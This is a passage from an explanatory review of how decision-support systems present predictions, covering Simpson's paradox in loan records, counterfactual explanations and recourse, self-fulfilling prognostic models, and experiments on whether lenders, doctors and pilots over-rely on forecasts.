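| Severely distressed | 200 of 400 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | −10 points |
| All | 210 of 500 (42%) | 140 of 500 (28%) | +14 points |

Although borrowers with a plan defaulted less often within each group, they defaulted more often overall because 80% of them were severely distressed, compared with 20% of borrowers without a plan. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

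A naive display would show the reviewer an expected default rate of 42% with a plan and 28% without. A reviewer who believed these figures would turn down every plan, mistaking a difference between people who had a plan and people who didn't for an effect of the plan. Checking the figures against the records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they correctly describe what happened to each group.

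If distress was the only thing that influenced both the staff's choices and the defaults, the bank can correct the mistake by comparing borrowers with the same level of distress. For a severely distressed borrower, the screen would then show a default risk of 50% with a plan and 60% without. Averaging the two equally sized distress groups gives a default rate for all 1,000 borrowers of 30% if everyone had a plan and 40% if nobody did. The staff's actual choices led to 350 defaults. If reviewers followed the naive display and stopped all plans, we would expect 400 defaults among the next 1,000 similar borrowers.

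But the table could look the same even if plans did nothing for mildly distressed borrowers. Suppose staff preferred to give plans to those with secure jobs, and the files don't mention job security. Suppose also that borrowers with secure jobs default 5% of the time and the others 25%, with or without a plan. If 75 of the 100 borrowers on plans had secure jobs, but only 100 of the 400 without plans did, we would expect 10 defaults in the first group and 80 in the second, as in the table.

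More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. The bank would do better to ask its staff how they chose and start recording the factors they mention.

### Changing an input is not acting in the world

A counterfactual explanation needs none of these conditions, because it describes only the model. The trouble starts when somebody treats it as a forecast.

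Suppose a reviewer reads that the model would have approved our applicant for $9,000 instead of $12,000. Offering her the smaller loan may not be safer, because the model learned from people who chose to ask for $9,000, and they may already have been more cautious borrowers. Cutting her loan doesn't make her more cautious, and it may even raise her risk of default if she needs $12,000 to buy the van she works from.

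Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, analyse a related mistake in advice to applicants. In their example, a lender approves a loan if salary + 5 × bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000, so the lender refuses. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so salary affects the decision in two ways:

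salary → loan decision

salary → bank balance → loan decision

To predict what a raise would do, Karimi and colleagues use a standard three-step method:

1. Work out what is particular to the applicant. Saving 30% of $75,000 gives a balance of $22,500, so the other $2,500 must come from something else.
2. Set the salary to its new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on salary. The new balance is 30% of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

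The new score is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000, which is exactly $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, although the raise in the counterfactual was $25,000.

A counterfactual can also overstate what an action would achieve. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who learn from a counterfactual that a higher rice field would give a better yield. A higher field is also colder, so moving there may not change the predicted yield at all. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on the inputs a counterfactual changes produces exactly the altered file it describes only if those inputs don't affect any others.

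They also compared the two kinds of advice on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classified as risky, the ordinary method's advice was to wait six years, while theirs was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 such people, the changes a person had to make deliberately were on average 39% larger under the ordinary method with one type of model, and 65% larger with another.

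If the causal graph is right, the method's recommendation can't take more effort than the ordinary suggestion, because the method searches for the action that takes the least effort and the ordinary suggestion is one of the candidates. The figures therefore show how large the difference might be, but they don't validate the graph. In practice, somebody has to supply the graph, and the method gives wrong advice if the graph is wrong.

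Even a perfect graph of this kind predicts only what the lender will decide. An applicant who borrows $5,000 from relatives and deposits it would reach the required balance and get the loan, but would be no more able to repay it. A reviewer needs to know what causes repayment, which may differ from what causes approval.

### What counterfactual advice takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, list other ways this kind of advice can fail. For example, it assumes that each change in an input corresponds to an action somebody can take. A man who reads that he needs $5,000 more income might move to a better-paid job and be refused again, because the model also counts his time with his current employer. If he had waited for a raise instead, his length of employment would have grown too, and a raise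 of less than $5,000 might have been enough. The explanation mentioned only income, so he couldn't have known that he shouldn't change jobs.

Wachter and colleagues had partly anticipated this, and suggested calculating changes in income together with changes in career. But that calculation still requires knowing how the two are connected.

Counterfactual advice also assumes that how much an input varies in the data is a fair guide to how hard that input is to change, which is the scaling problem described earlier. It ignores effects on the rest of the applicant's life. For example, staying in a job to get a loan may mean giving up better health insurance elsewhere. It also assumes that the model won't change, that moving further in the suggested direction never hurts, and that the model has only two possible outputs.

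Barocas and colleagues give examples of how the assumptions about the model can fail. A lender may retrain its model while the applicant is still saving. A model may favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who waits too long is worse off. Lenders also set interest rates, and the changes that get an applicant a loan at a high interest rate may differ from those that would get her a low one.

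The unmentioned input is probably the most relevant of these problems for reviewers. A reviewer who gives an applicant a counterfactual as advice should also tell her which other inputs must stay the same.

### Models that recommend an action

A simple way to forecast the results of several actions is what Jo and colleagues call "regress and compare":

1. Divide the past records by the action that people chose.
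2. For each action, train a model to predict the outcome from the person's characteristics.
3. Run a new case through all the models and recommend the action with the best prediction.

With the payment-plan records, this gives the right answer if the models use the level of distress, and the naive answer of 42% and 28% if they don't. A screen showing the predictions side by side would be a forward-looking explanation like those Jakubik and colleagues tested on people making lending decisions.

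A bank may also want rules that its staff can read. A prescriptive tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about a case, with a recommended action at the end of each branch. Some early methods for building these trees assume that the tree divides people finely enough that, within each branch, their characteristics did not affect which action was chosen. For our lender, a tree that splits borrowers by distress meets this condition. If the tree splits them only by region, each branch still mixes mild and severe distress, and the tree may recommend no plan for anyone.

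Jo and colleagues show that the tree may have to split on every characteristic, including irrelevant ones, before the assumption holds. This is a serious weakness, because people choose prescriptive trees for being short enough to understand. If the assumption doesn't hold, the tree that the method selects as optimal can be far from the best. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Optimal Decision Trees using Dynamic Programming* (2023) likewise notes that two of these methods can return trees that violate their own assumption.

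Later methods estimate outcomes separately from building the decision tree. *Optimal Policy Trees* (2020) first uses all the available characteristics to estimate what would have happened under the actions not taken, then searches for a tree that chooses actions with good estimated outcomes. The tree can be short because the estimates already adjust for differences between the groups that received different actions.

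Jo and colleagues can also estimate the default rate with a plan without modeling the outcome, by weighting the records. In our example, a mildly distressed borrower had a one-in-five chance of getting a plan, so each one who got a plan counts five times. A severely distressed borrower had a four-in-five chance, so each one who got a plan counts 1.25 times. The weighted defaults with a plan are 10 × 5 + 200 × 1.25 = 300 out of a weighted total of 1,000, or 30%, as before.

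Weighting becomes unreliable when an action was rare. If only two of the 500 mildly distressed borrowers had received plans, each would count 250 times, and one default could change the result greatly. A third approach, called doubly robust estimation, combines the weights with a model of the outcome. With enough data, it gives the right answer if either the weights or the outcome model is correct. None of these methods can correct for unrecorded reasons for choosing an action.

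### Models of the effect itself

Other models estimate the causal effect directly. Causal trees and causal forests, for example, group people by how much an action affects them. They were designed to estimate effects well, and a person or another program decides what to do with the estimates.

This matters when the bank can't afford a plan for every borrower. If it assigned plans by risk score, they would all go to severely distressed borrowers, who default three times as often as the others when neither group has a plan. But in our table, a plan prevents one default for every ten borrowers in either group. If severely distressed borrowers were so deep in debt that a plan couldn't help them, the bank would waste every plan it assigned by risk.

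van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, recommend models of this kind for treatment decisions, along with models that predict the outcome under each treatment. They add that both kinds require either large, good-quality randomised trials with detailed information on patients, or records in which it is plausible that no important reason is missing. The usual accuracy test doesn't work for them either. An ordinary model has to predict what happened under the old way of choosing treatments, while these models have to predict what would happen under a new one.

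### Asking a simulator

A developer who can simulate the situation does not need records of each option, because the computer can return to the same starting point and try every action in turn.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, a system that explains a self-driving car's actions by simulating what would have happened under different conditions. When a user asks, for example, why a car moved to the left lane, a language model reads a description of what happened and queries a driving simulator. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, make one behave differently from a given moment, or look up what one was doing. It reads each result, drafts an explanation and sends another query, for up to ten rounds.

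In one scene, the simulator showed that the car would have stayed in its lane if the vehicle beside it hadn't merged or hadn't been there. The language model concluded that the car had moved to avoid that vehicle. This conclusion has better evidence behind it than the fluent guess a language model might give without a simulator, because the simulator ran each "what if".

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten traffic scenes. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated the correctness of each explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with one the researchers had written. The ratings were 0.23 to 0.64 points higher with the simulator than without it. Claude also used the explanations to predict a car's destination and next action. With the simulator, its destination predictions were better for four of the five models, but its next-action predictions were better for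 only two and worse for the other three.

These results are weak evidence that AXIS would help a person. No people took part, and the accuracy figures are consistent with only 22 questions per model, so a gain of 14 percentage points would be three more right answers. The researchers also reported the best explanation from all the rounds, chosen by the judge's own ratings. The language models without a simulator apparently had only one attempt, so some of the improvement in ratings may come from picking the best of several tries.

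A simulated forecast also depends on the simulator. In this test, the other drivers were planning algorithms, which a computer can rerun exactly, but real drivers are less predictable. To simulate a payment plan, a programmer would have to specify how borrowers respond to lower instalments, which is what the bank wants to find out. Using a language model to predict the borrowers' responses, as some developers do for the websites that AI agents visit, doesn't remove this problem.

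### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even an accurate forecast can do harm if people act on it without knowing which action it assumes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. Until now it has treated all such patients. It trains a model on their records to predict who will survive six months, then treats only those with the best prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy, even though fast-growing tumours are the ones that respond to it.

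The table illustrates this case with invented numbers for 100 patients of each type. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, but it raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
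| Accuracy of the model's ranking (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rises because the model predicted worse outcomes for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital's response to those predictions made their outcomes worse. Twenty more patients have died, but someone who monitors only the AUC would conclude that the model has improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. Their calculations show that it can happen without extreme treatment effects, and that the AUC can rise by more than 0.1, as it does here.

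The model's 40% forecast was the survival rate with radiotherapy. A doctor would have seen whom to treat if the screen had shown survival rates of 40% with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing tumours, and 60% either way for slow-growing ones.

The hospital could have discovered the harm by checking calibration, which means comparing predicted rates with actual ones. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also studied calibration in this simple setting, where the old policy was to treat everyone or no one. They prove that if a model's forecasts match actual rates both before and after the hospital starts using it, the model has not changed treatment in a way that affected outcomes.

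But the hospital might respond to the mismatch by retraining the model on its new records. The model would then predict 20% for these patients, which would make treating them look even more pointless. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced, though this leaves the model less data to learn from.

Such a mistake could last for years. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the rule excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may get worse because they no longer get the machine. The technology might later improve enough to save them, but the hospital wouldn't notice because it no longer uses ECMO on these patients.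 Some of them might have died even with ECMO. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts these cases as self-fulfilling too, because acting on the prediction still changes how they die. The hospital can't learn from such a death whether the prediction was right.

A useful forecast can also look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose our lender starts with no payment plans, and its model predicts default rates of 20% for mildly distressed borrowers and 60% for severely distressed ones. Staff then give plans to the severely distressed borrowers, and only 50% of them default. With equal numbers in each group, the model's AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.66. A manager who judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it while it was helping staff prevent defaults.

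Reviewers who go against a forecast produce some of the missing evidence, because they create records of treated patients whom the model would have left untreated. But doctors are likely to make exceptions for patients who seem stronger than their files suggest, and these patients may do better with or without treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore favour a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, and compares how their patients fare. The result would reflect both the quality of the forecasts and what the caregivers did with them.

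## Do people decide better when they see predicted outcomes?

An accurate forecast is useful to a reviewer only if it changes decisions that would otherwise have been wrong. A person who sees the predicted result of each option may understand the choice better, or may just find the recommended option harder to refuse. Researchers have tested this with small groups of lay lenders, doctors and pilots, and more extensively with people who supervise uncrewed vehicles.

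### Predicted profits on loans

Jakubik and colleagues ran the most direct test. They recruited 121 people online, without requiring any experience of lending, and gave each 12 applications from Lending Club, a company through which individuals lent money to one another. Participants saw six facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and credit score, and an AI's recommendation to lend or refuse. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw how much weight the AI gave each fact, and another saw the profit or loss the AI predicted for each option.

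The AI was right about eight of the 12 test loans and wrong about four. Participants first practised on three other loans, one of them with a wrong recommendation, and learned the correct answer each time. They got no feedback on the test loans. In the table below, the first two figures for correct recommendations are derived from the paper's other results.

| Shown with the recommendation | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Discrimination | Correct decisions |
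| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 79.8% | 62.0% | 18 points | 65.9% |
| Weight of each fact | 81.6% | 62.5% | 19 points | 66.9% |
| Predicted profit or loss | 83.8% | 70.9% | 13 points | 65.5% |

People who saw predicted profits accepted more of the AI's recommendations, both right and wrong. Over 100 loans, with the AI right on about 67 and wrong on 33, they would gain about 2.7 correct decisions over people who saw no explanation by accepting more right recommendations, and lose about 3 by accepting more wrong ones. Accuracy therefore barely changed, but people became worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A lender that followed every recommendation without human review would have been correct 66.7% of the time, and no group did appreciably better.

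The increase in over-reliance was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14). Jakubik and colleagues call the experiment a pilot and planned a larger study to test the same patterns. The result is a reason to suspect an effect, but it does not establish one.

The effect is plausible, though, because of how the AI made its recommendations. It predicted a profit or loss for each option and recommended the one with the better prediction, so the figures on the screen always agreed with the recommendation, even when it was wrong. In the maze experiment, by contrast, a wrong route visibly ran through a wall. When the AI was wrong, some loan reviewers may have taken the predicted dollar amount as evidence for the recommendation, although both reflected the same mistake.

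Predicted losses influenced people more than predicted profits did. When the AI predicted a loss from lending, people who could see the figure followed its recommendation 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% of the time for people without an explanation and 68.4% for those who saw the weights (*p* = 0.08). Predicted profits made little difference. Jakubik and colleagues had expected this from prospect theory, which holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. This pattern would be bad for a bank, because its records don't show which refusals were wrongly confirmed.

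The experiment is weaker evidence about how forecasts compare with other explanations. The weights described the AI in general and were the same for every loan, so they could not help anyone judge a particular applicant. The "correct" decision was also an estimate of which option would pay better, not a record of whether the borrower repaid.

By that standard the AI was right on 85% of loans overall, but the researchers chose the 12 loans to include more of its mistakes. If people had followed right and wrong recommendations as often as they did in the study, but on a typical set of loans, those who saw predicted profits would have got about 76% right, against 74% for those who saw no explanation. The extra compliance improves accuracy once the AI is right more than about 69% of the time. But a lender that accepted every recommendation would get 85% right, so predicted profits would help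 only by making people override the AI a little less often.

### Doctors choosing a cancer treatment

Physicians might be harder to sway, since they can weigh a forecast against their training and other evidence. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) showed 32 physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For each case, the physicians chose between two treatments labeled only "red" and "blue".

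The physicians first saw the results of a simulated clinical trial, in which patients on the red treatment went longer without their disease getting worse. They then saw a simulated model's forecasts of survival and side effects for this patient under each treatment. Finally, they read about how the developers had supposedly trained and tested the model. At each stage they chose a treatment, without being shown a recommendation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

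The table gives five of the 12 cases. In the last one, the patient would not have qualified for the trial, and the model's training data contained no similar patients.

| Model's forecast for this patient | Trial and model cover such patients? | Physicians who changed treatment on seeing the forecast (of 32) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red better for survival, similar side effects | Yes | 0 |
| Red better for survival, worse side effects | Yes | 9 |
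| No survival benefit from red, similar side effects | Yes | 21 |
| No survival benefit from red, worse side effects | Yes | 28 |
| No survival benefit from red, similar side effects | No | 23 |

Physicians became more confident when the forecast agreed with the trial. When it disagreed, most changed their treatment choice but felt less sure of it, and they regained some confidence after reading that the developers had trained the model on similar patients. Committing to an answer beforehand did not stop them from switching.

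Hussain and colleagues interpret this as a tendency towards automation bias, because physicians followed the forecasts before they knew anything about the model's quality. The last case in the table best supports this interpretation. After the 23 physicians had switched to blue, all 32 read that the model had not been trained on any patients like this one. Their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again. The warning had more effect in another case, where nine physicians changed their choice.

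Many physicians also adjusted their confidence in response to checks they didn't understand. In three cases, they learned whether the model had reproduced the trial's results in a separate set of patient records. Their confidence sensibly rose when it had and fell when it hadn't, but 20 of the 32 physicians could not correctly describe this check afterwards.

It is less clear that the physicians relied on the model too much. The patients were invented and had no correct treatment, so nobody can count how often physicians accepted a wrong forecast. A trial reports averages, and a good forecast for one patient can be a sound reason to depart from them. In the last case the trial didn't apply either, so physicians had no solid evidence for red or blue. The two cases with similar side effects are more troubling. If the model only predicted no benefit from red, that was no reason to choose blue,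 and the trial still favoured red. However, Hussain and colleagues describe blue as the treatment the model supported, so blue's survival curves may have looked slightly better.

The screen labelled the trial's results "Population Level" and the model's forecasts "Patient Level", which may have made the forecasts seem more relevant. The physicians were also young, and all but three were still in training. Nonetheless, the study shows that a forecast can strongly influence people's decisions without an explicit recommendation. When there are two options and one main goal, showing which option has the better survival curve is effectively recommending it.

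### Forecasts that doctors rejected

Intensive care doctors were more willing to dismiss a forecast. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), 25 physicians thought aloud while planning treatment for patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Each physician worked through four complicated cases from real hospital records, three with some kind of AI display and one without.

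Two of the seven displays were forward-looking. The physician selected a treatment plan, and the software looked up the 100 most similar past patients. It showed how often those who had received that plan died, or later needed drugs to raise their blood pressure. If fewer than ten of the 100 had received it, the software showed no forecast.

Physicians used these figures most when they already had more than one reasonable plan. One physician was deciding whether to give a patient diuretics, which remove excess fluid, or not intervene. Predicted mortality was lower with diuretics, so the physician gave them. Others were reassured when several plans had similar predicted results, because they could then follow their usual practice.

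But for two of the patients, the predicted outcomes were best if doctors gave neither fluids nor drugs to raise blood pressure, and many physicians refused to believe it. One decided to give the drugs at once, reasoning that the patient's failing liver and kidneys needed a higher blood pressure. The forecast had at least prompted the physician to think of a reason for rejecting it.

The physicians were probably right to be suspicious. Doctors tend to give these treatments to sicker patients, so the treatments could look harmful in the records for the same reason payment plans did. The physicians could catch this without knowing statistics because they knew what happens to patients with very low blood pressure who go untreated.

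The study also suggests that a forecast can influence people just by drawing attention to an option. Every AI display for one patient mentioned diuretics, but not all included a forecast. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. A loan officer who sees a predicted profit for lending $9,000 instead of $12,000 might likewise benefit mainly from the reminder that a smaller loan is possible.

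Sivaraman and colleagues didn't grade the physicians' decisions, so their study doesn't show whether the forecasts led to better treatment. Only five or six physicians saw each case with each display, so the study is more useful for explaining how forecasts affect people than for estimating how often they do.

### Supervising uncrewed vehicles

Most of the evidence on showing people the outcomes a system predicts comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Much of it concerns operators who supervise drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Like loan reviewers, they must accept or reject what software proposes.

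In *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), working for the US Army, proposed a widely used three-level model of what such an operator should see. It builds on an older theory of situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Level 1 covers what the system is doing or proposing, level 2 the reasons for it, and level 3 the predicted outcome and how certain the prediction is. On a loan screen, level 1 would be "refuse", level 2 would be the applicant's late payments, and level 3 would be a predicted loss of $900 with some indication of how reliable that figure is.

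Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested these levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants planned missions for several kinds of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent offered them a preferred plan and a backup. They completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, the agent's preferred plan was wrong because of outside information, such as new intelligence or the commander's intentions. Participants performed better as the display became more detailed, without taking longer or having a heavier workload.

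This result contrasts sharply with the loan pilot, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of a forecast. Each display included everything in the simpler ones, so only the comparison between the two-level and three-level displays can show the effect of adding forecasts. Even then, level 3 adds both the expected result and how certain the system is of it. Participants also saw the agent's reasons alongside its forecast, so a bank that shows only a predicted loss can't assume it will get the same benefit.

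*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) systematically reviews 17 controlled experiments on transparent automation. The overall trend favoured transparency, but the effects varied with the task, the type of system and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display. Because "transparency" in these experiments can mean reasons as well as forecasts, the trend supports informative displays in general more than forecasts in particular.

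### Showing outcomes without a recommendation

If forecasts cause trouble by making a recommendation more persuasive, we could show the forecasts without the recommendation. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) argue for a broader version of this idea in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support*. In their view, when a system gives its answer first, the user has to reason backwards from the answer to check whether the facts support it. The system and the user in effect do the same work, and the user gains little from the combination. Zhang and colleagues would prefer software that helps the user reason forwards, from the facts to a decision.

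"Forward" here describes the direction of the person's reasoning, so such a tool need not forecast anything. One of their examples is software that directs a pathologist to the parts of a tissue image worth examining for cancer and leaves the diagnosis to the pathologist. Its designers tuned it to avoid missing dangerous areas, and checking a harmless one takes only a little time. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann also point out that people are bad at passively watching a machine that usually works, even if its explanations are good. They did not test their proposal in that paper.

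*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 professional pilots in a simulator, where they had to choose where to land in three emergencies. All of them had a table of nearby airports that showed the flight time to each, the fuel that would remain on arrival, and runway and weather details. A quarter of the pilots had only this table. Another quarter also received up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. Others got continuous support, in which the system highlighted possible problems at each airport both before and during the emergency but recommended none. The rest had the highlights in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

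In the most revealing emergency, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The system recommended nearby Hanover, which looked sensible, but it did not account for the many other aircraft that would also divert there and fill it up. The researchers counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| What pilots had besides the table of airports | Chose Hanover without considering traffic (of 8) |
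| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 |
| Recommendations | 6 |
| Continuous highlights | 4 |
| Highlights, then recommendations | 3 |

Pilots with recommendations were significantly more likely to make this mistake than pilots with only the table (*p* = 0.02, in a test only for an increase). The increase was not significant for the other two groups. Showing that continuous support is safer than recommendations would require comparing those groups with each other. The same test gives a *p* of about 0.16 for six pilots versus three, and about 0.30 for six versus four.

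The highlights also misled some pilots. Berlin was a good alternative to Hanover, but its runway was slightly wet, and the system marked this in red. Pilots with only the table saw the same runway report and were not much concerned. Many of those with highlights also considered the wet runway harmless but found the colour hard to ignore. A display can therefore influence which option people choose without recommending one.

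The plain table used as a baseline was itself a forward-looking display without a recommendation, since flight time and remaining fuel are predicted outcomes of flying to each airport. Only one of the eight pilots who used it chose Hanover without considering the traffic, and five of the others gave traffic as a reason for avoiding it. We can't tell how much the forecasts contributed, because every group had them, but they evidently didn't stop pilots from considering factors the system had missed. Unlike predicted profits, the forecasts don't sum up how good each option is in a single number, so a pilot has to decide what matters in the emergency.

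Leaving out the recommendation may slow decisions when time is short. After an engine failure, pilots with only the table took about 85 to 119 seconds longer to decide than the other groups. When a passenger had a heart attack, the group that had used highlights in normal flight and then received a recommendation decided fastest. Many of these pilots had already picked the nearest airport as a fallback, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Those who saw a recommendation without this preparation had to check it first and took 82 seconds longer, though the difference was not significant at the usual level (*p* = 0.07).

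In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians to decide quickly whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Clinicians made more correct decisions with a simulated AI that summarised the patient's information and recommended a treatment than with no AI, even though the AI was sometimes wrong. The summary alone didn't significantly improve decisions, but the two AI displays didn't differ significantly from each other either, so the recommendation may not have been what helped. The recommendation appeared at the end of each case, after many clinicians had already formed an opinion, and they often used it as a check.

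*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts and Zhang, 2025) compared an AI that recommended investments with one that asked people for their reasoning and then built on it. According to a companion paper, *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), people who explained their reasoning first made fewer trades and had slightly better diversified portfolios. The AI that recommended investments gave people more new ideas for less effort. A bank could similarly ask a loan officer for a provisional view and reasons before showing the predicted losses, but this would take more of the officer's time on every file.

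### Why the results differ

Forecasts seemed to help vehicle operators but not loan reviewers. A likely reason is that the operators knew things the software agent didn't. They could compare the agent's plan with the commander's intentions, while the loan reviewers had only six facts that the AI had already used. The systems' error rates can't explain the difference because they were almost the same. The agent was right in five of eight missions and the loan AI on two of three loans.

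A forecast is valuable to a reviewer who has outside information, because they can adjust it. Suppose an automated system refuses a loan that would make the lender $1,500 if the borrower repays and lose $6,500 if he defaults. At the forecast 30% risk of default, the expected result is 0.7 × $1,500 − 0.3 × $6,500, or a loss of $900. But the reviewer knows that the borrower has just started a secure job, and has good evidence that this halves the risk. At 15%, the expected result is a profit of $300, so the reviewer should overturn the refusal.

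To make this calculation, a reviewer has to see the risk and the two amounts separately, not just the word "refuse" or "expected loss: $900". The screen also has to show which information the model used, because a reviewer who halves the risk because of a job the model had already taken into account would count the job twice. This was a common worry among the pilots. More of them wanted to know exactly which information the system had used, such as whether the flight time included the approach, than how it had reached its results.

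This may also explain why expertise protected some doctors more than others. The intensive care physicians knew how fluids and blood pressure drugs work, so an implausible forecast conflicted with what they knew. The cancer doctors chose between treatments labeled "red" and "blue". Hussain and colleagues hid the treatments' names to keep earlier experience from influencing the results, but this also kept doctors from using much of the knowledge they would normally use to question a forecast. Half of the participants were internal medicine residents, not cancer specialists. Forecasts might have less influence on more senior oncologists choosing between named drugs.

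People's decisions also depend on what they learn about the system's mistakes. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models how a judge's willingness to follow a risk score might change with experience. In one model, the judge follows the score less after seeing it make errors. In another, the judge has a limited capacity to act on warnings and starts to ignore them when the system labels too many people high-risk. Raji and Liu supported these models with earlier research and simulations but did not test them on new participants.

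If the models are roughly right, a short experiment may be a poor guide to how reviewers will respond to forecasts at work. The participants in the loan pilot saw a wrong recommendation during practice, which may have made them more careful than a bank employee who rarely hears of one. An employee who saw predicted losses all day might also stop paying attention to them, so the losses might no longer have the strong influence they had in the pilot. The bank could let its reviewers practise on old loans with known results, as Jakubik and colleagues did. But those loans would include no refused applicants, so reviewers would get little practice at spotting wrongly predicted losses.

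## Do these displays make people too confident?

A reviewer can read a display correctly and still conclude too much from it by mistaking a correlation for a cause. After reading that one fewer late payment would have led to approval, the reviewer might approve our applicant's loan on condition that she pays by automatic transfer. This wouldn't help if she paid late because she had no money.

A forecast can also mislead reviewers about an individual loan. An expected loss of $900 is an average over many similar borrowers, most of whom may repay in full, but a reviewer who sees that figure on the screen might think this loan will lose money.

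Both errors can occur when the display is accurate and the recommendation is right, so measuring over-reliance doesn't detect them. Researchers have studied them mostly in people giving career advice, playing a game or reading scientific results. Those experiments show how a loan reviewer might go wrong, but only a few of the studies below involved people reviewing an automated system's advice.

### Office plants and higher salaries

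People often work out causes by imagining what would have happened otherwise. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, describe older research about a runner who takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and then loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if she could have taken one without that side effect, because they can picture her running well. A counterfactual about a model has the same form, so people may also read it as a claim about causes.

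To test this, Tešić and Hahn asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors. Some, such as education and working in the public or private sector, plausibly affect pay, while others, such as having an office plant or a smart watch, probably don't. Expensive clothes and a penthouse apartment are more likely to result from high pay than to cause it.

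One group of 30 people heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also saw a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the AI would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how confident they were in that answer. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the factor to raise his salary. The recommendation measures causal belief, since someone can expect penthouse tenants to be well paid without advising Tom to rent a penthouse.

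Tešić and Hahn then repeated the experiment with 271 new people, about half of whom also read a warning. The table gives the *p*-values for the comparisons without the warning.

| Groups compared | Expecting higher pay, first experiment | Expecting higher pay, second experiment | Recommending the action, first experiment | Recommending the action, second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
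| No AI and prediction only | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.74 | < 0.001 |
| Prediction only and prediction with counterfactual | 0.36 | 0.31 | < 0.001 | 0.02 |
| No AI and prediction with counterfactual | 0.002 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

(The published text attaches the 0.02 to a different comparison. The table follows the full list of tests in Tešić and Hahn's preprint.)

When groups differed significantly, the group that had seen more of the AI's output gave higher ratings. In both experiments, people who saw counterfactuals were more willing to recommend the actions than people who saw only the prediction, but they didn't rate the factors as significantly better predictors of pay. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed what people thought would cause a raise. In the first experiment, the difference in recommendations appeared for the seven more doubtful factors. Recommendations about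 education and sector were high in every group and didn't differ significantly.

The effect was small. In the first experiment, differences between the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in recommendations. That figure is consistent with treating all 837 ratings as independent, although each person gave nine. If the tests did this, the exact *p*-values deserve little weight, and the second experiment's *p*-value of 0.02 is fairly weak evidence that the result replicated. Tešić and Hahn also analyzed each kind of rating separately and did not test whether recommendations rose more than expectations did.

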